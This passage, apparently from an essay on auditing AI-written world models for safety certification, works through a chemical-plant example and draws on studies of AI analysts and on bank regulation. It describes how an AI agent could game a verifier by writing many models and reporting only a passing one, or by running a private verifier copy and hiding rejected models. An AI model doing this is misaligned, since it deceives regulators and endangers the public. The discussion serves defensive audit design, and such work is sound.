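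Selection alone can be enough to produce a passing model if the agent makes many attempts. Suppose a plan is unsafe under 95% of the admissible models an agent might write. If the agent writes 100 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At the price in the experiment, writing them would cost less than two dollars, although running the verifier could cost far more. A reviewer who received only the passing model would find each of its assumptions admissible.

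### Is a belief enough, or does it take an instruction?

In two other experiments, a stated belief had much less effect. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran 4,946 analyses using four AI models and three datasets, on red cards in football, programmers' speed with AI assistance, and television news and political views. It told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and explicitly instructed others to search for support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the immigration question under each set of instructions.

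| Experiment | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of an instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Reproduced 72% of the human gap | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest | Support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points higher than among sceptical agents |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Changed the methods but not the average estimates | Claude Code's support rose from 10% to 90% of runs, and Codex's from 15% to 25% |

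Several design differences could explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues' agents had to fit 100 models and report exactly one, and their instructions reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round. They also ran on different AI models. An AI system that revises a world model until the verifier accepts it is closer to this arrangement than to a single open-ended analysis, so a developer shouldn't rely on the more reassuring results.

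Claude Code's support for the hypothesis jumped even though its estimates barely changed. Alizadeh and colleagues traced the jump mainly to missing decision rules. Without the instruction to find support, half of Claude Code's conclusions quoted a rule, set in advance, for when the data would count as supporting the hypothesis. With the instruction, only two of the 20 did, and most runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

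An agent can't change a plan's verdict this way, because the safety specification sets the limit and the verifier does the comparison. But it could change which assumptions count as admissible if nobody wrote down the rule for admissibility first.

### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A reviewer may not be able to tell from one model whether somebody selected it, but can ask how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, short for multiverse value, for this purpose. It is the probability that an analysis drawn at random from a stated distribution of sound analyses would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, from the same data. Let T be the result of the random analysis and t₀ the reported result. Then

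m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction. Like a p-value, the m-value is the probability of an extreme result, but it is calculated across different analyses of the same data rather than across hypothetical new datasets under one analysis. The Minimum Specification Perturbation instead measures the smallest number of decisions an analyst must change to overturn a claim.

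The *Agentic Bootstrap* estimates the distribution by having AI agents, some with opposing beliefs and some with none, analyse the data. The system logs every model they fit, and an AI reviewer removes the unsound ones. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced over 6,000 models, and 4,392 remained after review. The whole exercise cost about $100.

One human analysis found an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning only about 1.5% of the agents' models gave a result at least as negative. If the human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among statistically significant results, it was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

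Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. They may be right, but a result can also look extreme because the agents rarely used the method that produced it. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never fitted.

For a certificate, only one direction matters, so an auditor can use the one-sided version,

m = P(H(π, A) ≤ H(π, a₀)),

where A is a random admissible combination of assumptions. This is the share of admissible models under which the plan looks at least as safe as it does at the baseline. If all values in the plant's original ranges are equally likely, the share is about 0.7%. The baseline is therefore an unusually favourable model, even though each of its four values lies within its range.

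The m-value alone doesn't establish whether a plan is safe. A plan with a low m-value might still pass under every less favourable model, and a single witness is enough to overturn the verdict even when the m-value is moderate. The m-value also depends on whose agents supply the distribution. A developer could make its baseline look ordinary by having its own agents write thousands of optimistic but admissible models.

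### Agents that look for the decisive choice

An auditor can use agents to look for assumptions that overturn a result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) did this for ten papers published in a leading management journal. For each paper, one agent listed the analytical choices and the options for each. A second agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid and decided how to test for statistical significance. A third ran the selected combinations, and a fourth checked the third agent's code.

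The agents proposed 1,857 options, rated 952 of them valid and ran 1,755 specifications, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Gao and Xiao counted a paper's conclusion as surviving a specification if the effect kept its direction and remained statistically significant. The main claims survived in zero to 78% of specifications. The effect usually kept its direction in more specifications than it kept its significance.

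In several papers, a single choice or diagnostic check was decisive:

| Paper | Choice or check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leaving out control variables measured after the policy began | The effect stayed positive in all 216 specifications but fell to about half its published size |
| C | Treating units in the same area as independent evidence, although the policy applied to whole areas | Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150 |
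| E | Using units that the policy already covered as a comparison group | Without those comparisons, 78% of specifications pointed the other way |
| J | Checking for an "effect" before the action took place | 90 of the 91 surviving specifications wrongly showed one |

Paper C made the same kind of mistake as a plant model that treats related failures as independent. Paper J's conclusion held in 47% of specifications, but nearly all of those failed a basic check, which is another warning against counting flips.

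The original papers mostly didn't discuss the choices that mattered most. Five also made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data contradicted. One of these stated that calculating uncertainty at the level where the policy applied made no difference, but when the agents tried it, every headline result lost statistical significance. Where authors had identified and defended an important choice, the agents' results often supported them.

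These results show that agents can find decisive assumptions that finished papers left undiscussed. They can't show how often published findings are fragile, because Gao and Xiao didn't choose the ten papers at random. The code reviews also found that the agents had made five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones, including an invalid procedure that an agent had labelled a randomisation test. An auditor should therefore rerun the verifier on any witness that an agent reports.

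### Finding assumptions that nobody listed

Agents can also reveal gaps in a list of assumptions. Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list to classify their agents' decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that 33% of the 1,120 items extracted from 207 of the football analyses fell outside that list.

ForkSCOPE instead builds its list of decisions from the analyses themselves. AI models read each analyst's code, extract every decision and group the decisions that answer the same question. ForkSCOPE found 317 questions, with a total of 777 options, in 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data. Of the questions that analysts faced most often, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier study's list.

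The result isn't entirely stable, since repeating the grouping step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 questions. All 40 questions that more than ten analyses had faced came out the same in a second build, and most of the variation was among rarer questions. This is a problem for a safety audit because the assumption that everyone overlooked will probably be rare.

An auditor could apply the idea to the plant by asking many agents to write a world model from the same documents, without showing them the certified one. The auditor would then add each assumption on which the models differ to the list. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of including the link between the power supply and the control room, the chance that at least one of 150 agents includes it is about 95%. The auditor would still have to notice that one model among the 150, so a tool that reads all the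 code would be useful.

### Logs of the rejected models

Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw a summary of each final analysis and passed most of them. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor the full transcript of each run, including the intermediate results. It rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to seek support, compared with 21% to 23% of the other runs. Those agents searched more blatantly than the agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment, so the transcripts don't fully explain the higher rejection rate. Among the runs that the auditor accepted, the agents told to seek support still reported it more often.

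A written explanation can't replace the code. According to Balaji and colleagues, 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the analysts' code but not in their reports. The system could recover only about 64% of the decisions from the AI-written reports alone.

For a world model, the log should contain every candidate model, its verdict and the reason for dropping it. This would save the auditor work, because any rejected model that is unsafe and admissible is already a witness. The verifier is a good place to keep the log, since the author has to run the verifier to get a verdict. But a developer could run a private copy of the verifier and submit only the chosen model, so the log is reliable only if the developer has a legal duty, or some other strong reason, to disclose rejected models.

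### Auditors with different starting beliefs

If beliefs influence which models an agent explores, an auditor can use this by starting some agents with the belief that the plan is unsafe, some with the belief that it is safe, and some with neither. In the immigration experiment, the opposing agents' models overlapped a good deal, but each side tried its favoured measure more often. An audit that used only neutral agents might neglect both measures.

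Using several AI models also makes the agents' choices of method more varied. Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about stock market trading. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on one Anthropic model chose one type of statistic, while every agent running on another chose a different type.

The agents should work separately, because they copy one another. When Gao and Xiao showed agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates among agents using the same type of measure shrank by 80% to 99%. On trading volume, most agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, and most that had counted shares switched to dollars, so they weren't converging on a better method. In trial runs without barriers between them, agents found and copied one another's files.

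### Judges who don't see the verdict

Somebody has to decide which proposed assumptions are admissible. A judge who knows that b = 0.12 would overturn the certificate may be stricter or more lenient about that value, depending on which result they want. In Gao and Xiao's procedure, the second agent rates every option before anyone runs any specification. ForkSCOPE's viewer shows how much each question contributes to the variation in results, but hides the direction in which each answer moves the result.

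For the plant, the judge would receive the field study and the maintenance log and decide how high b could be, without learning that the verdict changes within the disputed range. This is hard to arrange, because an expert who knows the formula can work out how b affects the verdict. None of these experiments compared blind judges with informed ones, so they did not measure how much blinding helps.

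Blinding doesn't make judges agree, either. When a model from OpenAI repeated Gao and Xiao's whole procedure on the ten papers, it gave the same rating as the original model to only 66% of the options they had in common, and it reached the same overall conclusion on six papers. On three of the other four, the models disagreed about which significance test was appropriate, a decision each had made before seeing any estimates. An auditor should therefore consult several judges and report where they disagree.

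### When the author and the auditor miss the same thing

An AI auditor may overlook the same things the AI author overlooked. The formula for the plant's shutdown channels applies here too. Suppose the author and the auditor each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous assumption. If their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each one's misses have a common cause, both miss it 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)², or 11%, of the time. If they always miss the same things, the auditor adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%.

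No one has measured this share for world models, but AI analysts do have habits in common. In the stock-market experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line by the same standard method. None used the approach based on relative changes that 58% of human teams had used in a similar study. This may be partly because the task asked for an average change per year.

Using another vendor's agents helps only to some extent. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the modelling decisions behind pairs of analyses, scoring overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical decisions). The median overlap was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, but only 0.38 between Claude Code and human teams and 0.45 between Codex and human teams. Miao and colleagues found that m-values based on different vendors' agents ranked the human results in almost the same order. This is reassuring if both sets of agents cover the sound analyses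 well, but they would agree just as closely if both left out the same methods.

In every case that Gao and Xiao observed, omitting an assumption made the paper under review look more robust. On the fourth paper where the two models in their study disagreed, the OpenAI model never proposed adjusting for the groups' different trends before the policy began. The paper's conclusion survived in 46% of that model's specifications, compared with 10% when the original agents included the adjustment. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling proposals from several models.

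People are another source of variety. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of team at assessing whether social-science results could be reproduced. Better AI models may change that ranking, but skill isn't the only reason to include people. If the author and the auditor are both AI systems working from the same documents, an error in the documents can mislead both, even if different companies built them. An operator who was in the control room during the last power cut would know whether the displays stayed on without relying on the documents.

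## Who should define the assumption space?

Whoever sets the ranges for the assumptions can settle the result before the search begins. A chemical plant operator who remembers the last power cut knows something about the plant that an outside auditor doesn't, but the operator also works for the company that wants the plan approved.

Suppose the owner sets them. The operators train every month, the owner argues, so r, the chance that they fail to recover, should stop at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Raising r and b (the share of common failures) together then gives only 4.3×10⁻⁵ harmful events per year, which is below the limit of 5×10⁻⁵. No other pair of changes exceeds the limit either, so the flip distance rises from two to three. The owner then points out that the two shutdown channels come from different manufacturers, and stops b at 0.01 instead of 0.1. With all four assumptions at the upper ends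 of their ranges, the harm rate is now

H = 0.4 × 0.2 × [0.01 × 0.02 + (0.99 × 0.02)²] ≈ 4.74×10⁻⁵.

Harm rises with every assumption, so this is the worst case, and no search can find assumptions that overturn the certificate. A critic could instead let b rise to 0.25.

| Upper end of r | Upper end of b | Flip distance | Worst case, events per year | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.05×10⁻³ | 2,090% |
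| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.65×10⁻⁴ | 930% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.86×10⁻⁴ | 372% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | No flip | 4.74×10⁻⁵ | 95% |

Both of the owner's reasons may be true, but they need very different amounts of evidence. Under the statistical cut-off applied earlier to the maintenance log, 14 successful drills in a row would justify capping r at 0.2, if the drills resemble a real emergency. Capping b at 0.01 would take about 300 recorded channel failures with none shared, and the log holds twenty. Raising the cap on b only slightly, from 0.01 to 0.012, would also bring back the flip, with a worst case of 5.04×10⁻⁵.

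Five groups could reasonably claim a say in the ranges:

| Who | Knowledge | Incentive | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or owner | Knows the design, the logs and the near misses | Wants the plan to pass | Weak, as a judge in its own case |
| Regulator | Sees many plants, each from outside | Fears accidents, but may favour large firms | Strong, where the law gives it the task |
| Independent experts | Know the equipment, but not this site | Depends on who pays them | Depends on who appoints them |
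| Affected public | Knows the surroundings, seldom the equipment | Bears the harm, and may also need the jobs | Strongest on how much risk to accept |
| Opposing parties | Patchy, but they look where others don't | Want to find a flip | Entitled to a hearing, but not to decide |

### The developer's claim to know best

The developer has a serious case for defining the assumption space, because it wrote the plan, holds the maintenance records and employs the people who run the equipment. An outsider who doesn't know that the channels have separate power supplies may insist on a wide range for b, and a safe plan could then fail.

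Banking supervisors accepted a similar argument in 2007, when the Basel II rules came into force. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The older rules sorted loans into a few broad categories. Basel II let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve every model. In Germany, a bank also had to show that it had used the model in its own decisions for at least three years.

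Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked the estimates against German loan records. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same firm might have one loan from a bank whose estimate affected how much capital it needed and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet have that effect. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If the supervisor had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76%.

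Approval and yearly checks didn't prevent this. Banks had to compare their models with actual defaults every year and correct them if necessary. But in an earlier draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) reported that defaults on these loans exceeded the predictions in each of the five years from 2008 to 2012. A regulator of the plant couldn't make this comparison, because harmful events are too rare.

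The banks apparently knew about the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they reported as lower. The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital, and the link between required capital and actual losses was weaker where banks could estimate more of the parameters themselves. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion deliberately, though they accept that others are possible.

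It needn't have involved anyone falsifying a number. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly. But default rates exceeded the estimates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. A supervisor who looked only for estimates that dropped on the day of the switch would have missed this.

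A bias of this size would make the plan for the plant fail. If the owner's upper end for r is 22% too low, the correct figure is about 0.26, and the worst case in the last row of the first table rises to 6.1×10⁻⁵.

The developer should therefore supply the first list of assumptions and all the records, but someone else should set the ranges. The interest rates also suggest comparing what the developer tells the regulator with what it relies on when its own money is at stake. If the plant's maintenance department stocks spare parts expecting 5% of failures to affect both channels, the owner can't credibly set the upper limit of b at 1%.

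### How close should the regulator be?

The best argument for having a regulator define the assumption space is that it has no plan of its own to get approved and can apply the same ranges to every applicant. Evidence from Europe supports this, but only for a regulator at some distance from the firms.

In November 2014, the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, while national authorities kept supervising the smaller ones. The same capital rules applied to both groups. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared the risk weights that German banks reported for loans to the same firm. A risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts when a bank calculates its required capital. Under national supervision, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same firm, although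 their losses on those loans were higher. After the change, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to those of the smaller banks, which removed most of the gap.

The new supervisor was stricter and more even-handed but less informed. Among less risky loans, the large banks' models became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Their estimates also bunched together, as one would expect if supervisors could no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones. Haselmann and colleagues found that some of the riskiest lending moved to the smaller banks, which still had the more lenient supervisor. A developer could likewise take its plan to whichever country allows the narrowest ranges.

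For the plant, this suggests dividing the work. A national body could set minimum ranges, such as requiring the range for b to extend at least to the value suggested by field data for that type of equipment. A local inspector who knows the site could add assumptions and widen ranges, but not narrow them. Banking has moved in a similar direction. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes proposals to stop banks from using their own models for some kinds of lending and to constrain the inputs for others. It also describes a simple limit on total borrowing that doesn't depend on the models, and so constrains banks whose risk weights are implausibly low.

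Under minimum ranges, a plant with unusually good separation between its channels would have to pass the same test as an ordinary one, so its owner would gain less from the extra engineering. The owner should therefore be allowed to use a narrower range if evidence, such as the 300 failures, supports it.

### Experts, neighbours and opponents

Independent experts are good candidates to judge ranges because they have seen similar equipment fail elsewhere and have no stake in this plan. But their judgement can be optimistic too. For example, the old handbook's 5% for shared valve failures was based on expert opinion, and field data later supported 12%. It is also not obvious who counts as an expert. When Saltelli and colleagues recommended global methods as good practice, they conceded that they couldn't speak for everyone who does sensitivity analysis.

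People who live near the plant can contribute facts that neither experts nor owners think to record, such as how often the local power supply fails. But their strongest claim to a role in defining the assumption space is that it involves value judgments. The safety specification includes a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and Ammann wants such decisions to be close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection. The assumption space includes a similar decision about how much confidence to require. In the earlier Bayesian example, the plan passed when the rule required 95% confidence and failed when it required 99.5%. No measurement determines which level to use, so the people who would suffer from a mistake should have a say in it.

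Opposing parties, such as competitors, unions or campaign groups, have the strongest motive to find assumptions that everyone else missed. They also have a motive to exaggerate, so they are better at proposing assumptions than at judging them.

Robust decision making is one way to bring these groups together. The parties first list the uncertainties, options and goals together. The analysts then test the plan in a set of futures that includes each group's view of the world. The parties look at the results, reconsider the list and start another round. At the plant, a union might add tired night shifts and the neighbours might add power cuts. After the first round, everyone would see that b and r matter most and could concentrate on those.

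This procedure suits people who want to improve a plan together. In an audit, however, a party could also use the second round to remove any assumption that caused a flip in the first. The parties need to learn from the results, so the list can't be completely frozen. Anyone could add an assumption after seeing the results, but removing one would require new evidence.

### Starting from the failure

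In another approach, the analyst assumes that the plan has failed, works out what would have to be true for that to happen, and only then asks whether those conditions are plausible. This avoids setting ranges at the start.

British financial regulators have required this of banks and other firms under the name *reverse stress testing*. In an ordinary stress test, someone chooses a bad scenario and checks whether the firm survives. According to *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime* (2010), the FSA required firms to identify the scenarios most likely to make their business models unviable. A business model becomes unviable when the market loses confidence in the firm, so that others refuse to trade with it or lend to it. *Reverse stress testing* (2023), a statement from the FSA's successor, the PRA, still requires firms to test their business plans "to failure".

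A firm can't pass this kind of test by choosing mild scenarios, because it has to report some that would destroy it. The plant's owner couldn't just report "no flip within our ranges" and would have to state which values of b and r make the plan unsafe. But the firm keeps a lot of control. In an earlier version of the rule, from the PRA rulebook, the firm itself identified the circumstances and assessed their likelihood, and its senior management had to approve the results. An owner could therefore report a genuine witness and dismiss it as too unlikely to matter, so someone independent still has to judge its likelihood.

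Drug regulators use a similar method when patients drop out of a trial and nobody knows how they fared. In a *tipping-point analysis*, the analyst makes the assumptions about the missing patients steadily worse for the drug until the trial no longer shows a benefit.

In an invented trial, 200 patients receive a drug and 200 a placebo, and 40 in each group drop out. Among those who stay, 88 of 160 patients on the drug improve (55%), compared with 64 of 160 on the placebo (40%). If the dropouts did as well as the others in their group, 110 patients on the drug and 80 on the placebo improved, a clearly significant difference. If the placebo dropouts still improved at a rate of 40% but the drug dropouts did worse, the difference remains significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 12 of the 40 drug dropouts (30%) improved.

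The company usually runs this calculation, and the regulator's reviewers decide whether the tipping point is plausible. A low rate of improvement among the patients who left is easy to believe if they left because of side effects, but not if they left because they moved house. The company doesn't have to defend a range in advance, and the reviewers don't have to agree on a probability.

Someone still chooses which assumptions to vary. If half of the placebo dropouts improved, instead of 40%, the conclusion no longer holds when fewer than 40% of the drug dropouts improved. A company that reported only the calculation assuming 40% for placebo would make its result look more robust than it is.

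An auditor could report the plant's tipping points in the same way. With L and p at their baselines, the plan becomes unsafe when b passes 24% if r is 0.1, 12% if r is 0.2, and 4% if r is 0.5. These tipping points don't depend on the upper limit anyone sets for b or r, so the owner can't change them by narrowing a range. With fifty assumptions, however, a full list of tipping points would be too long to read, so the auditor would have to choose which to show.

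### Sensitivity auditing

*Sensitivity auditing* extends the audit beyond the model to the people who made it and their reasons. Saltelli and other researchers developed it for models that influence policy, and set it out as a checklist of seven rules. Among other things, the auditor looks for unstated assumptions, asks whether the mathematics is there mainly to impress, and checks that the model addresses the question people care about.

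Saltelli and colleagues require the analyst to check for inflated or deflated uncertainty in the inputs, which is the most important check for ranges. A modeller deflates uncertainty by using ranges narrower than the evidence supports, which makes a conclusion look firm. Someone who wants to prevent a decision can inflate the uncertainty until the model seems to support no conclusion.

Applied to the plant, the check compares each disputed limit with its source:

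| Proposed limit | Available evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner: b up to 0.01 | Twenty failures, none shared, which allow values up to about 0.14 | Deflated |
| Owner: r up to 0.2 | Monthly drills, if the records show at least 14 successes in a row | Fair for ordinary upsets, untested in a blackout |
| Critic: b up to 0.25 | Field studies suggest 0.11 to 0.20 | Slightly inflated |

An auditor can do this without knowing anyone's motives. It also helps to look at all the changes together. If an owner narrowed ten ranges and every change favoured the plan, the auditor should ask for the evidence behind each, even if each looks reasonable alone. Ten unbiased, independent judgements would all fall on the same side only about once in 500 times.

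The check needs evidence to compare a range with, and there is often none for the assumptions that worry auditors most. It also examines only the ranges that someone proposed, so it would miss an assumption that the owner left out.

### Rules for setting the space, and ways around them

The ranges should be fixed before anyone knows the plan, so that an owner can't discover that b = 0.012 causes a flip and then stop the range at 0.01. But if the ranges are public, the developer can design the plan around them. Suppose the range for b stops at 0.1 for every plant. An AI system looking for the cheapest plan that passes might have one contractor service both channels on the same day. The real b could then rise to 0.2, a value the search would never test.

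The US Federal Reserve has faced this problem with its yearly stress test of large banks. It writes a scenario for a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses with its own models, and uses those estimates to set part of the bank's required capital. Business groups sued over the secrecy of the test, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In October 2025, the Fed's Board proposed to publish the models and scenarios for comment.

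One governor dissented. Barr (2025) predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and would temporarily rearrange their balance sheets to look safer. He also expected a "one-way ratchet", in which banks would object to every part of the test that raised their required capital and stay silent about the parts that were too lenient.

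Barr saw the same tendency in changes that the Board made to the models before any comments arrived. Three of the new models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Board said that changes to another model, of the banks' income, would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, partly because that model relies on estimates from the banking industry.

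The Board adopted the reforms in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will seek comments on the models and scenarios every year. The banking groups dropped their lawsuit on December 3 (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). It is too early to know whether banks will game the test as Barr predicts. But the dispute shows that a regulator can't simply keep its assumptions secret, because firms have a fair complaint when they fail a test they couldn't examine.

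A compromise is to publish the method for setting the ranges but keep the numbers sealed. The regulator would announce that b will follow the field data for the equipment and servicing arrangements in the plan, plus a stated margin. It would deposit the actual ranges with a third party before the plan arrives and make them public afterwards. This prevents both sides from adjusting the ranges to suit the result. It works less well over time because a developer that submits many plans will learn roughly what the ranges are. The regulator should therefore also change some of the assumptions from one round to the next.

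The second rule gives outsiders a right to add assumptions, which addresses the omissions that no search can find. But the ratchet that Barr describes could easily undermine it, because a large developer has the resources to comment on every range, while the plant's neighbours may not know that the consultation exists. To counter this, the rule could require data for narrowing a range but only a stated mechanism for adding an assumption. The regulator could also fund a group to argue for wider ranges. Attackers in security exercises have the same role, and they can do it well without believing that the system is unsafe.

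Next, anyone who excludes an assumption should have to give a reason. This isn't enough on its own, because an AI system can write a plausible reason for any exclusion with almost no effort. After a judge who hasn't seen the verdict has ruled on each exclusion, the auditor should therefore publish how that exclusion affects the verdict. For the plant, allowing r up to 0.5 again while keeping b at or below 0.01 gives a worst case of 1.2×10⁻⁴. Allowing b up to 0.1 again while keeping r at or below 0.2 gives 1.9×10⁻⁴. Either change flips the verdict, so the plan passes only if both of the owner's exclusions are right. A reviewer with limited time can concentrate on those two and ignore exclusions that don't affect the verdict.

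The last rule requires developers to disclose the models they rejected. Voluntary disclosure probably won't work, because developers with more to reveal have more reason to keep quiet. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) provides some support for this, finding that banks that had underreported their risk more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that implied higher capital requirements.

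A legal duty would work better. The regulator can discourage secret runs on a private copy of the verifier by requiring the developer to register each version of the world model before running it, and by punishing unregistered runs severely enough that employees have a reason to report them. It can also watch for signs that don't depend on complete records. Under a rule used by German supervisors, loan officers could overrule a model's estimate of default, but if they did so too often, the supervisor could ask the bank to revise the model. For a world model, the equivalent sign would be many revisions made straight after an unsafe verdict.

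### Can opponents block every plan?

Developers will object that an open list gives their opponents a veto. Opponents can keep adding assumptions until one overturns the certificate, and with AI agents they could add thousands in an afternoon. Even if every proposal fails, answering them takes time, and the opponents may only want a delay.

Part of this objection disappears if proposing an assumption is separate from admitting it. Anyone may propose the assumption that both channels always fail, but a panel would reject it because the maintenance records contradict it. The panel could also apply Okubo's rule for causal graphs and require a mechanism or an explicit reason.

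A more practical problem is the length of the list, which a quota can limit. If each of the five groups could add 20 assumptions to a list of 50, the list would grow to 150. With three alternatives per assumption, it would produce about 15 million combinations with at most three changes. A thousand machines that take a minute per run would need about ten days to test them, compared with nine hours for the original list. A quota also makes opponents choose their best proposals. It may exclude a good one, so unused places should pass to anyone who can show that an important danger is still missing. A fixed deadline would limit the delay.

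Some assumptions would make any plan fail, including the current schedule. If b is 0.25, for example, the current schedule may be just as unsafe as the AI system's. The panel should evaluate the current schedule under the same assumptions and publish both results. An assumption that makes both schedules unsafe isn't a reason to prefer the current one, though it may be a reason to repair the plant.

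The hardest proposals to judge have a clear mechanism but no data for or against them. Whoever can get the evidence most easily should have to provide it. For a power cut that blacks out the control room, the owner should, because the owner has the wiring diagram. If the owner refuses to produce it, the assumption stays in. But nobody holds a document that rules out deliberate sabotage by an employee, or a kind of fire that has never happened. For those, the panel has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before the search may ignore it. Opponents will sometimes win that argument when they shouldn't, and a safe plan will then be delayed by the wait for evidence that may take years to collect.

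## What should follow when an overturning assumption is found?

Suppose the panel accepts that b, the share of common failures, could be 0.1 and that r, the chance that the operators fail to recover, could be 0.5. These values raise the chemical plant's harm rate to 1.08×10⁻⁴ a year, about twice the limit. The regulator now knows that the certificate depends on at least one of the two being lower. The plant may still meet the limit, because the true values may be close to the baseline, where the rate is 2×10⁻⁶ a year.

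Ben-Haim (2018), in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, describes a case where such an assumption was false. In the months before the Tet holiday of 1968, American intelligence analysts saw many signs that North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces were preparing to act, but they believed that the enemy would never attack during the holiday. Without that belief, the same evidence pointed to a possible large offensive. The offensive began on 31 January. Ben-Haim admits to having the benefit of hindsight. If the enemy really had been unwilling to attack during the holiday, the assessment would have depended just as heavily on that belief and would have been right.

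### Five possible responses

**Correcting the baseline** is right when the evidence supports the witness's value better than the certified one. If the panel replaces the plant's baseline of no shared failures with the 12% from field data, the plan still passes, but its safety margin falls from a factor of 25 to slightly less than two. Raising r to 0.2 would then be enough to overturn the certificate, so the flip distance from the corrected baseline is one. The regulator still has to decide what to do about r.

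**Gathering evidence** makes sense when the evidence is easy to collect, arrives soon and could settle the matter. With b at 0.1, the plan passes if r is below 0.23. Twelve successful drills in a row would support that at the 95% level, so a year of monthly drills might be enough. To rule out the same witness by showing that b is low enough, the owner would need 72 recorded channel failures with none shared, and the log holds twenty.

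If the operators do fail one time in ten, as the baseline assumes, they have only a 28% chance of getting through twelve drills without a failure. Some drills should be run with the displays switched off, because the concern is power cuts. Drilling cannot remove every witness, because the plan is unsafe even with r at its baseline when L (upsets per year), p (the failure probability of one channel) and b are at their upper ends.

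The regulator can certify the plan on the condition that a stated assumption continues to hold, and name signposts that would reopen the case. This works if people can see the assumption fail before anyone gets hurt. For example, an inspector can check that the control room still has its own power supply. A condition on the number of upsets is much weaker, because a higher rate may not show up in the count. The plant averages two upsets a decade at the baseline rate, and if that rate doubled, it would still have two or fewer in about a quarter of decades.

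**Change the plan.** This is the best response when the witness is credible, the evidence would take years and a repair is affordable.

**Refusing the plan** is right when nobody can rule out the witness, monitor for it or repair the plan against it with reasonable effort, and a safer alternative exists. The last condition matters because refusing the plan leaves the current schedule in place.

### If every plan can be overturned, would the audit forbid everything?

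The strongest objection to worst-case auditing is that an auditor with enough freedom can find a witness against any plan, so rejecting every plan with a witness would mean rejecting all of them. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) made the same argument about laws that require regulation of possible risks even without proof that significant harm is likely. He called the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

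The admissibility rule partly addresses this by excluding far-fetched assumptions before the search. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, agrees that a worst case is useful only if it is meaningful, and that one drawn from everything the laws of science allow may be too conservative to be useful. But he adds that when people understand a process poorly, they may not be able to tell an extreme possibility from a negligible one. Almost any plan will therefore still have some admissible witnesses against it, and the regulator needs a rule for choosing between imperfect options.

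Suppose the plant has four options and there are three sets of assumptions, each further from the baseline than the last. The figures are invented and show expected losses in millions of dollars a year, including accidents, equipment and lost production.

| Option | Baseline | Moderate departure | Severe departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the AI system's plan unchanged | 1 | 14 | 40 |
| Add a third shutdown channel | 5 | 11 | 18 |
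| Run at reduced output | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Close the plant | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Four common rules each favour a different option:

| Option | Worst loss (maximin) | Largest regret (minimax regret) | Loss stays within 10 up to (info-gap) | Average loss (weights 90%, 8%, 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged plan | 40 | 28 | Baseline | 2.8 |
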